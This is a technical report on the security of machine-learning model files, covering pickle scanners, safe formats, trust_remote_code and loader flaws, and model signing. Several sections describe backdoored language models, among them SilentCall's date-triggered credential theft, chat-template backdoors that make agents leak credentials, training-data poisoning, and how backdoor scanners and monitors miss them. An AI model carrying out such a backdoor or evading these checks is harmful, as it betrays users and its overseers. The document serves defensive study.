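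### What goes wrong with a permission list

A permission list fails by refusing safe files. The user sees an error and can investigate, whereas a gap in a block list gives no sign that anything is wrong. The danger is that users get tired of the errors and switch the protection off, as the developers of flair and NeMo did.

Fickling, the pickle analysis tool from Trail of Bits, has included a permission list for machine learning since September 2025. The firm built the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. It left out any function that could:

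- run code or lead to code running
- read or change the parts of an object
- import or fetch other Python objects
- start loading another serialised file.

In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because the clean files came from the same hub as those used to build the list, and the firm made the malicious files by adding harmful code to clean ones. Trail of Bits still advises developers to avoid pickle if they can.

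Liu and colleagues doubt that one list of permitted functions can serve every framework, because each framework needs different functions and keeps adding new ones. Trail of Bits argues, in effect, that most popular models use the same few functions. Both can be right, because a company with a dozen models can test whether a list covers them all, but a public hub has to handle whatever people upload.

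Hugging Face uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function that appears on neither. Liu and colleagues warn that people who see many false alarms will stop reading the warnings. Even a careful user may miss a dangerous function, because many have innocent-sounding names.

A permission list also doesn't help if the software fails to apply it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026) describes a bug in Fickling versions up to 0.1.11, where an earlier check marked every import as already reported, so the permission-list check skipped them all. Fickling's separate block list also had a gap until version 0.1.7, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026).

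### A detector that learns from examples

SafePickle, which Ohayon and colleagues published in February 2026, checks pickle files without using a list of functions. It calculates what share of a pickle's instructions are of each type, such as GLOBAL or REDUCE. A machine learning model then compares this mix with examples of harmless and malicious files.

The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. They trained several models on some of the files and tested them on the rest. The best model caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. These percentages imply that the model caught 14 of only about 16 malicious files in the test, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

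Even a false alarm rate of 3% is high when attacks are rare. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 scan found about one malicious model per 4,800 pickle-based models. At those rates, a scan of 10,000 pickle-based models would produce about 300 false alarms and find at most two or three malicious models.

SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. On the PickleBall collection, without retraining, it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. After training on part of that collection, it flagged about 4% of the harmless files and caught 86% of the malicious ones.

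SafePickle caught all nine scanner-evading files that the researchers recreated from Liu and colleagues' study, as well as five real malicious files. It could also unpack compressed files that defeated other scanners. But it doesn't check which function a file calls, so it can't tell a harmless call from a harmful one if the mix of instructions is the same. Catching nine known tricks is also weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

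The table compares the tools on the PickleBall collection. Ohayon and colleagues' copy had three more harmless files and two fewer malicious ones.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One permission list | 100% | 38% |
| PickleBall | A permission list for each library | 100% | 20% |
| SafePickle, without retraining | Learned detector | 93% | 39% |
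| ModelScan | Block list | 89% | 6% |
| Casey and colleagues' tracer | Watches system calls during loading | 52% | 0% |

Ohayon and colleagues give SafePickle a higher combined score than PickleBall on this collection, even though PickleBall did better on both measures. They also report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file, while the PickleBall researchers counted 16 false alarms among 252. A few differences in the files tested cannot explain such a large gap, so the two teams probably ran ModelScan or counted its warnings differently.

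The tracer raised no false alarms here but missed 40 of the 84 malicious models, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. The 2024 scan in which Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found 14 malicious files may therefore have missed some attacks.

### Old models and the cost of replacing them

The joint guidance of March 2026 accepts safe loading flags, while ANSSI would forbid pickle no matter how an organisation loads it. Australia's ISM-2072 applies to the format in which a model is stored, so a pickle file does not comply even if it passes a scan or an organisation loads it with restrictions.

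The best reason for tolerating pickle files is that many useful models exist only in that format. In March 2025, PickleBall examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained pickle files, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files. Qin and colleagues report a much lower figure, 9.3%, but it covers only repositories created since July 2025, which suggests that many of the remaining pickle files are old.

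Replacing an old model can be expensive. Someone has to understand the code that created it, rebuild any custom objects and check that the new version gives the same answers. The original developers may have left, and retraining may cost more than the model is worth.

The record of flaws alone does not settle whether a scanned or restricted pickle file is acceptable. Researchers look hard for faults in popular security tools, and developers have fixed both flaws in PyTorch's loader and many of those in scanners. But some weaknesses were not fixed. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models, told Liu and colleagues that one reported route was an intended feature. Fixes also protect only those who install them, so an organisation that relies on a scanner or restricted loader has to keep installing updates for as long as it keeps the pickle file.

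Ease of conversion is a stronger argument against tolerating pickle files. A file that PyTorch's loader accepts by default contains little besides tensors and simple Python types, so an engineer can usually convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine. Files that are hard to convert tend to contain custom objects, and the loader rejects many of those. Restricted loading therefore helps least with the old models where an exception is most justified.

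A clean scan is not enough to justify loading a stranger's file without restrictions. A restricted loader is a reasonable temporary measure if the organisation uses PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, confirms that no library has turned the restrictions off, and isolates the machine. If the loader rejects the file, the organisation can try a tool like PickleBall, run the model in a sandbox or find another model. Turning the restrictions off on an ordinary server would allow any malicious code in the file to run there.

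## Can a model in a safe format still lead to code execution?

Yes. A safetensors or GGUF file contains no instructions for its loader to follow, but the software around it can turn settings, templates or accompanying scripts into running code. That software can also have bugs that a malformed file exploits. Developers can fix most of these problems without changing the file format. The hardest case is a model that needs its publisher's Python code to work. Australia's ISM-2072 and France's R6 mainly address how an organisation stores the model itself, so they don't cover many of these problems.

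### Settings that become function calls

Some libraries use a complex model's settings to decide which Python objects to create. Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, is a common tool for this. Its `instantiate` function reads a name and arguments from the settings and calls whatever has that name. Developers normally use it to build part of a model, but the name can refer to any Python function, including one that runs text as code. The GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions do much the same in a pickle.

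In January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that passed settings from model files to Hydra without checking them:

| Library | Developer | Where the settings were | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | A configuration file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | config.json, next to the weights | 31 July 2025 |
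| ml-flextok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | config.json or the safetensors header | June 2025 |

The flaw in Uni2TS, a library for forecasting models, affected versions up to 1.2.0, according to the security company Aviatrix. The library works only with safetensors files, so a user could have followed every official recommendation on formats and still been exposed. The attacker would have changed a few lines of config.json and left the weights unchanged.

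With ml-flextok, the harmful settings could even be in the safetensors file's header metadata. The safetensors library correctly returned them as plain text, but ml-flextok then decoded the text and passed it to Hydra, so loading a valid safetensors file could run code.

NVIDIA repaired NeMo with a permission list that involves two checks. NeMo first checks that a name begins with the name of an approved package, then finds the item and checks that it is an expected class or comes from an expected module. The second check is necessary because an approved package may itself give access to a dangerous function. Hydra's developers added a warning to their documentation and wrote a list of blocked names, but Unit 42 found the list easy to bypass. As of January 2026, the list was not in any released version.

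Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws by December 2025, although the one in NeMo had apparently existed since at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on the hub rely on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Not all of those are necessarily vulnerable, because Hydra is harmless when an attacker can't choose the names it receives, but these three libraries may not be the only ones with the problem.

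### Python files next to the weights

Some models need code that no general library contains. For example, researchers who invent a new way to represent each word's position in a sentence have to publish the Python code for it along with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs such code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs.

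*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in 4.65% of repositories on the model hub ModelScope. Nearly two thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text. The researchers identified custom code by a tag or by typical file names, so some of the models may work without it.

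Scanners built for model files are little help here. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other tools on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that could run during loading. General source-code checkers did find weaknesses. One of them, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, most often for unsafe data loading, including with pickle. A repository can therefore offer its weights as safetensors and still have a script that opens a pickle file. These warnings point to risky programming but don't show that anyone meant harm.

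Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent all this, but in 2026 researchers found ways past it. Pluto Security discovered that a line in config.json could name another Hugging Face repository as the source of a kernel, a small program that speeds up calculations on a GPU. Transformers then downloaded that repository's Python package and ran it without the user's approval, whatever format the weights were in.

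Pluto Security says the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers that also had the optional `kernels` package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range is more convincing because the discoverers traced the flaw to an August 2025 code change. Updating to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw whichever range is correct.

People downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times while the flaw was open, but the `kernels` package only about 1.7 million times. The second figure is probably the better guide to how many installations were at risk, though both include repeat downloads.

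Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto Security first reported the flaw. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among several routine repairs, and the public vulnerability entry followed 81 days later. An organisation that waits for such entries before updating would have stayed exposed during those 81 days.

A related flaw affected the loader for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, the loader in Transformers 5.2.0 took the `trust_remote_code` setting from the model's own configuration. A malicious repository could therefore allow its own code to run even after the user had refused permission. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes the same mechanism.

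Someone other than the computer's administrator can sometimes turn on `trust_remote_code`. ChromaDB is a database that AI applications use to search documents by meaning. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* reports that any logged-in user with permission to update a collection could make a ChromaDB server load a Hugging Face model with this option on. The administrator might never have approved a model with custom code.

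### Chat templates that run as programs

A chat template, whether in a GGUF file or among a safetensors model's tokeniser files, is usually a small Jinja program that runs each time the software prepares a prompt. Jinja can run templates in a sandbox that limits their access to the rest of Python. Without the sandbox, a template from a stranger's model can run any code. SGLang, a program for serving language models, had this flaw in its reranking function, which sorts search results by relevance. CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published it as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. The hidden code ran when a request reached the reranking function, so a model could load normally and cause harm later.

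The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT/CC had received no patch from SGLang's developers when it published the flaw, and that it advised using Jinja's sandbox. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the developers have since fixed it. The Python package llama-cpp-python had a similar flaw in 2024, and vLLM fixed a less severe one in the same kind of code in late 2025. Three projects made related mistakes in about two years, which suggests that developers tend to think of templates as formatting.

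The sandbox prevents a template from taking over the computer, but the template can still change what the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added hidden instructions to the templates of 18 models. The instructions took effect only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase. The models' factual accuracy then fell from 90% to 15% on average, but it did not change measurably when the phrase was absent. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

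Those models only gave wrong answers, which is a different danger from code execution but can lead to it when the model controls an agent that can use tools. Fogel and colleagues also used templates to make agents leak credentials and insert harmful code into software. These tests involved no loader bugs, and the template used only ordinary Jinja features.

GGUF users are especially exposed to altered templates because model developers usually publish full-size weights and leave others to make the compressed GGUF versions. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. Checking the templates would be far less work than checking each file, because one review could cover hundreds of files.

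### Bugs in the software that reads the file

A model in a safe format can still lead to code execution if the program that opens it doesn't check the numbers in the file. A GGUF file, for example, includes a count of its tensors. The program multiplies this count by the space each tensor's description needs and reserves that much memory. If the count is extremely large, the result may be too big for the program's number type and wrap round to a small value. The program then reserves too little memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. An attacker can craft a file that exploits this to run code.

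Researchers at Cisco Talos found several errors like this in 2024 in llama.cpp, the program that most people use, directly or through other software, to run GGUF models. In one of them, CVE-2024-21836, the faulty calculation used this tensor count. Talos confirmed the flaw in one snapshot of the code from January 2024, and the developers have since added the missing checks. The ONNX library had a milder error, CVE-2024-27319, in versions up to 1.15.0. The library could read slightly past the end of some text, which may leak data or crash a program but does not by itself run code.

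Memory errors are most common in languages such as C and C++, which rely on the programmer to stay within the reserved memory. Much of llama.cpp and ONNX is written in C++. Hugging Face wrote its safetensors library mostly in Rust, which prevents most of these mistakes, and the format is also simpler for software to read. GGUF is as "non-executable" as safetensors, but its users depend more on keeping their software up to date.

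Even a program that only displays a model can be exploited. Netron draws a diagram of a model's layers, which is sensible to check before running a stranger's file. HiddenLayer reported in August 2026 that the desktop version of Netron, up to 9.1.2, displayed layer names without sanitizing them. A malicious name could hide parts of the diagram or, combined with an unpatched flaw in the browser software that Netron uses, lead to code execution.

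### Packages around a safe file

Companies often wrap the weights in a larger package that records how to load and run the model. MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking and storing models, uses a folder with a configuration file called MLmodel. This file can specify a Python module that loads the model, and the module may be in the same folder.

HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (8 September 2026) reports that MLflow imports the loader module without checking it. The import alone runs an attacker's code, before MLflow reads the weights, so it should make no difference whether the weights are in safetensors or pickle. The flaw, CVE-2026-79721, has a severity score of 8.6.

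Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) lists every version from 0.0.1 onwards as affected, and neither source names a repaired version. Until a repair is available, the practical defence is to control who can add or change models in the company's MLflow store and to load unfamiliar packages on an isolated machine. The attacker does not need access to the victim's computer, because MLflow can fetch a package from a remote store and load it in one step.

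Unpacking a model file can also be dangerous. NeMo models come as archives, and HiddenLayer found in 2024 that a crafted archive could write files outside the folder meant for it. An attacker could then execute code by overwriting a file that another program runs. NVIDIA fixed this in version r2.0.0rc0, well before the repair to NeMo's settings.

### Can developers fix it without breaking honest models?

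Most of the flaws described here can be fixed without breaking legitimate files. Legitimate NeMo models don't need to call dangerous functions, so they still load after the fix. Ordinary chat templates work in a sandbox, and a GGUF reader that checks its arithmetic still opens every valid file. By contrast, blocking function calls in pickle files would make most existing ones unreadable.

Safetensors and GGUF are still preferable to pickle despite the long list of flaws, because up-to-date software protects users against the known ones. Anyone who loads a stranger's pickle without restrictions is exposed on any version of Python.

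MLflow fits the distinction less well. By design, an MLflow package can specify the module that loads it, and some legitimate models probably depend on this. Removing the feature would break those models, so MLflow's developers are more likely to ask for the user's permission, as Transformers does.

The distinction is weakest for `trust_remote_code`. A model with a new architecture can't run without its publisher's code, so running that code is as much a designed feature as anything in pickle. Hugging Face can't remove it with a patch, but it can leave the feature off until the user agrees and keep the code in separate files that a reviewer can read. Pickle offers neither safeguard by default, and a reviewer needs a special tool to see its instructions.

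The protection this permission provides depends on who gives it. An engineer who has already chosen a model will probably set the option to get it working, particularly if the model is well known. Siddiq and colleagues' example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model among the most prominent open releases of 2025. Few users will read the code first, and the publisher can change it after they do. The LightGlue and ChromaDB flaws also show that a model's publisher or another user may be able to give the permission in the engineer's place.

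The fix in Transformers 5.3.0 made the boundary between defect and option even less clear, because it turned part of the vulnerability into a feature that users can switch on. Hugging Face blocked the line in config.json but kept the ability to download and run kernels. Kernels now need `trust_remote_code=True` unless they come from the company's official `kernels-community` organisation.

An organisation should therefore treat enabling `trust_remote_code`, like loading a pickle file, as a decision to run a stranger's program. Refusing custom code is less disruptive than refusing pickle. Less than 2% of repositories on Hugging Face include custom code, and if a later version of Transformers adds a model's architecture, users no longer need the publisher's code.

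### How far the two rules reach

In R6, ANSSI recommends keeping the files that hold a model's parameters separate from executable code. The code can still be in other files, so a repository with safetensors weights and separate Python files complies. R6 does not address whether anyone should run those Python files, and it does not cover harmful settings in config.json, a template in a tokeniser file or a bug in the program that reads the weights.

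Other parts of the French guide partly address these gaps. R20 extends regular integrity checks from the model to scripts and binaries, and R23 recommends testing the security of the whole system before it goes into use. An integrity check would catch changes made to a config.json file after the organisation downloaded it, but not malicious content that was already there.

ISM-2072 is slightly more open to argument because it refers to "AI models" rather than parameters. If an MLflow folder or a NeMo archive counts as the model, a Python module inside it could breach the control. ISM-2086 gives some support to this reading because it lists "AI models, structures and weights", which suggests that a model is more than its weights. However, ISM-2072 requires a non-executable file format, and a folder of separate files is not obviously a file format. Most assessors would probably check only the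 weights file.

The wider reading could also rule out any model that comes with its own Python code, no matter how carefully the organisation had reviewed that code, and perhaps any model with a chat template. The Australian Signals Directorate has given no sign that it intended such a broad restriction.

Neither reading covers bugs in the loading software, but other Australian controls do. Under ISM-2041, developers should use memory-safe languages or, less preferably, memory-safe programming practices. The manual's introduction to secure development lists Rust as one such language. A team that builds an application on llama.cpp doesn't choose the library's language, but it can test the library for known weaknesses under ISM-2028 and keep testing it under ISM-2102.

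The manual's definition of software artefacts expressly includes configuration files and third-party libraries, so a config.json file needs the same scan for malicious content under ISM-2026 as any other file that developers bring in. That scan might still have missed the line that Transformers misused, because the line contained only the name of a repository. ISM-2058, which requires validation before deserialising, fits that case better. A developer could meet it by accepting only the settings that a given type of model needs.

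## How can a recipient check where a model came from and whether it was altered?

A recipient can compare a model's files with published hashes, check the publisher's signature and read a record of how the publisher made the model. These checks reveal changes made to the files after publication, but not whether the weights were safe when published. A file that contains only numbers can still hold a backdoor or hidden malware, and the tools that look for them miss many cases.

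### A backdoor that waits for a date

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears by training small language models to work as programming assistants that steal credentials.

Researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes tasks by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the harmless version, the system date was before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant issued one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's written reply was the same in both.

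After training, the models issued the upload command in at least 99.6% of tests dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of tests with earlier dates. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned the upload, whereas the original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same upload in a conversation. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from models trained only on the harmless conversations, so a buyer could not have detected the poisoning by comparing test scores.

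Adding clean data did not make the poisoned examples less effective. In 161 training runs, models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often learned it from 1,000 or more, whatever their share of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also stole credentials on ordinary requests, which makes them easier to detect.

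Here the attacker was the model's publisher, but an outsider can also plant a backdoor by getting text into the training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input, even though the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. Producing gibberish is simpler than adding a hidden command, which may be why it took fewer examples.

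### How well do backdoor scanners work?

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different output settings.
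2. It picks out fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It ranks the fragments by how much they behave like triggers.

The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because part of the phrase often sets off the backdoor too.

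According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence because it is worse at detecting backdoors whose output varies, such as those that write insecure code.

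Later tests found bigger gaps. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a released scanner, also tested with 510 settings, flagged none of 18 models whose backdoors respond to a type of task instead of a phrase. It extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18, but there was no trigger phrase to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, so the scanner's assumption of memorisation may not hold for every backdoor.

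Haselhorst and colleagues propose training a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the backdoor's trigger. When prompts were ranked by this difference, those related to the trigger ranked higher than chance in all eight models with planted backdoors. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method also requires a separate training run for each suspect model.

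Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, the largest of these comparisons. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 short pieces of text and counted how often each one caused the unwanted behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had included that trigger among the texts to try, which an auditor could not do. Methods that calculated a likely trigger from the weights never found the right one. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

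Inspecting the weights cannot reveal some backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks while keeping the weights statistically almost indistinguishable from those of honestly trained networks. Such a backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The proof covers only this type of backdoor, so it does not show that backdoors like SilentCall are undetectable.

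### Malware hidden in the order of the weights

Older techniques for hiding malware in a model overwrite the least important digits of many weights. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) instead changed only the order of the weights.

Rows of weights in a language model can swap places without changing its answers, if the matching weights elsewhere move too. The order of the rows can therefore carry a message. Four different rows have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, enough to represent any of the 16 four-bit numbers. In general, *n* different rows have *n*! orders and can store log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down. Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, has 32 layers with 14,336 movable rows each, and can hold 714,470 bytes in total this way.

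Wood and Stringer filled that space with an animated image, saved the model as a safetensors file, and recovered the image perfectly. Real malware ranges from a few kilobytes to several megabytes, which means many samples would fit.

A safetensors file cannot run malware hidden in it, so an attacker also needs a small program to extract the malware. That program could arrive in a pickle file, in Python code published with the model or by some other route. It consists mostly of ordinary array operations, so a malware scanner may not flag it.

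Antivirus software cannot detect the payload either, because the payload does not exist as a sequence of bytes until somebody decodes it. A recipient can find the change by comparing the model with the original. Without the original, the recipient cannot distinguish the order from a random one if the attacker used a secret key. Wood and Stringer therefore advise recipients to destroy any hidden content without trying to detect it.

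### Altering the weights to disarm them

Content disarm and reconstruction removes possible threats from every file, whether or not it looks suspicious. Gilkarov and Dubin mention two earlier proposals for applying it to weights. One changes random bits, and the other, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits.

Small random changes destroy simple hidden payloads, but a technique called MaleficNet adds error correction so that its payload survives them. Quantisation seems to defeat MaleficNet but makes the model less accurate. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) instead proposes shuffling the weights in ways that preserve the model's answers, and reports a loss in test scores of around 0.01%. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of defence.

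NeuPerm moved only about 60% of the weights in the language model its developers tested, so an attacker could hide a payload in the rest. It removed none of the payloads that Wood and Stringer hid in the part of a small model that represents words. Wood and Stringer's own method moves every weight and removed all the payloads they tested, including those stored in the order of the rows.

Shuffling has a small cost because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the rounding. Wood and Stringer measured how often an altered Mistral 7B chose the same next piece of text as the original:

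| Change to the model | Same choice as the original |
|---|---|
| Shuffling, worst of five trials | 98.61% |
| Q8_0, a mild form of quantisation | 98.43% |
| Q6_K, a stronger form | 95.11% |
| LLM.int8(), another 8-bit method | 94.93% |

These figures overstate the loss of accuracy, because a different choice is not necessarily worse. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers ran a smaller model with more precise numbers, though that takes more memory.

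Shuffling a model's weights does not remove a backdoor, because it preserves the model's behaviour, including its response to a trigger. Shuffling also changes the file, so the publisher's hash and signature no longer match. An organisation should therefore verify the original first, shuffle the weights on an isolated machine and then sign the new version itself. Shuffling is most useful for models from unknown publishers. Keeping unapproved code off an organisation's servers already makes it much harder for an attacker to extract a payload.

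### From a hash to a provenance record

SHA-256, a common way to calculate a hash, produces a 64-character result for a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change is obvious.

A matching hash shows that the recipient's file is the one the hash describes. But an intruder who controls a model's web page can replace both the file and the hash, so Australia's ISM-2027 accepts a hash only if it is sent over a secure channel.

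A signature also shows who vouched for the file. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the file cannot sign the replacement as the publisher without that private key. A signature is therefore a good way to meet ISM-2086's requirement to verify a model's source and integrity.

The recipient still has to know whose signature to expect, because someone imitating a well-known publisher's name can validly sign files with their own key. A signature made with a stolen key is also valid.

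A provenance record describes how the file was produced. It might list the original model, the datasets, the version of the training code and the machine that ran it, with a hash for each input. Ideally, the system that produced the file signs the record so that recipients can detect any later change to it.

If a volunteer converts a company's pickle file to safetensors, the volunteer's signature shows who released the converted file. A provenance record identifies the original file and the converter version, so another engineer can repeat the conversion and compare the weights.

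The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar approach, reproducible builds, for whole models. The developer releases the components with instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums. This is realistic for a conversion or a small model, but few recipients could afford to repeat the training of a large language model. Even if they did, small differences in hardware or rounding could produce different weights. The Directorate also says that tools that track every change to a dataset are still in development.

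### Signing a model with several files

Suppose a company wants to sign a model with three files: config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, the company's software:

1. calculates a hash for each file
2. lists the files and their hashes in a manifest
3. signs the manifest with the company's private key
4. saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

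The recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, calculates the three hashes again and compares them. If somebody has changed the number of layers in config.json from 32 to 33, only one byte is different. The comparison might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7a91 | e05c | No |
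| tokenizer.json | 3f6b | 3f6b | Yes |
| model.safetensors | c2d8 | c2d8 | Yes |

The software should reject the whole model, even though the weights are intact, because a harmful setting in config.json can be enough to make vulnerable software run code.

An attacker could edit the manifest to include the new hash, but then the company's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the attacker signed the edited manifest with another key, the new signature would be valid, and the recipient's software would detect the switch only if it required the signer to be the company. The software should also reject files that are not in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could add a Python script without changing anything the company signed.

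A single signature over the whole list also stops an attacker from combining the weights of one genuine release with the tokeniser of another. The attacker could still supply a complete older release with a known flaw, so the recipient needs to check the version too.

### Who signs models

The specification comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. They announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), and the specification followed in June.

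The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format works with models of any type or size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a publisher can sign: with a company certificate, a certificate it issued to itself, a bare key or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With a bare key, the recipient needs a trustworthy way to get the public key. With Sigstore, the recipient specifies which account should have signed the model and which login provider should have confirmed that account. The publisher has no long-term key to protect with Sigstore, but anyone who takes over the account can sign in the publisher's name.

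NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That commitment does not cover other publishers' models in the catalogue. OpenSSF reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the specification, and describes experiments there to make signing easier for publishers. If a model has no signature, a recipient can still record the hashes of the files it tested and reject any later download whose hashes differ.

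Signatures depend on cryptography that organisations are now replacing with standards designed to resist quantum computers, such as NIST's FIPS 204 (August 2024). In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and would move to the newer standards sooner.

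### AI bills of materials

A signature identifies a model's publisher, but a recipient may also need to know what went into a product. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists these components. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, an organisation can search its AIBOMs for that model's name or hash to find every product that contains it.

Two common formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for listing ordinary software and now cover AI. CycloneDX can list a machine learning model as a component and describe its training and intended use. SPDX has had separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. An entry for a model can include the hashes of its files, so the recipient can check whether the files on their disk match the ones listed.

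Governments have also set minimum contents for these lists, at least for software in general. In August 2025 the US agency CISA published a draft update of its country's 2021 minimum elements for software bills of materials. The draft would add a hash for each component, among other things. A buyer who wants information specific to AI, such as the training data or the format of the model file, should ask for it in the contract.

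The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to choose models whose AIBOM, or an equivalent document, lists the sources of training data and the known limitations. A planned addition to the OpenSSF specification would let publishers include details in the signed file, such as training data sources and the hardware used. The signature would show who supplied these details, but a publisher could still omit a dataset or list one without knowing that it contains poisoned documents.

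### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Verification compares a file with its source, so it cannot reveal changes made before publication. The Australian Signals Directorate states this limit for data and applies the same verification methods to models. The publisher of a model like SilentCall would sign it correctly, and every hash would match. An honest publisher could unknowingly do the same with a model that had learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages.

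Signing still reduces the number of people a recipient has to trust. Without it, anyone who can write to the repository could replace the model. If a backdoor is found later, the signature also shows which release contained it and who published that release.

A recipient can limit the harm from an undetected backdoor by monitoring what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier picks out dangerous commands, and a language model then checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every upload of credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands, with an average delay of about half a second. All the malicious commands were the same, so the test does not show how well the monitor would detect others.

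If an agency's model approves applications that contain a secret phrase, a command monitor would not detect the problem, because each approval looks like an ordinary answer. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests comparing models trained on different data and investigating when their answers differ. The agency processing the applications could run a sample of them through a second model from another developer. This costs more, and it fails if both developers trained on the same poisoned documents.

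## How does an organisation comply with a format rule, and how is that checked?

An organisation complies by finding all its model files, checking each one's real format, replacing or converting the unsafe ones, and getting approval for any unsafe file it keeps. An assessor then looks for evidence, ideally a test in which the organisation's systems reject an unsafe file.

Suppose an Australian government agency that pays grants has to show how it meets ISM-2072, which requires a non-executable format. It uses three models:

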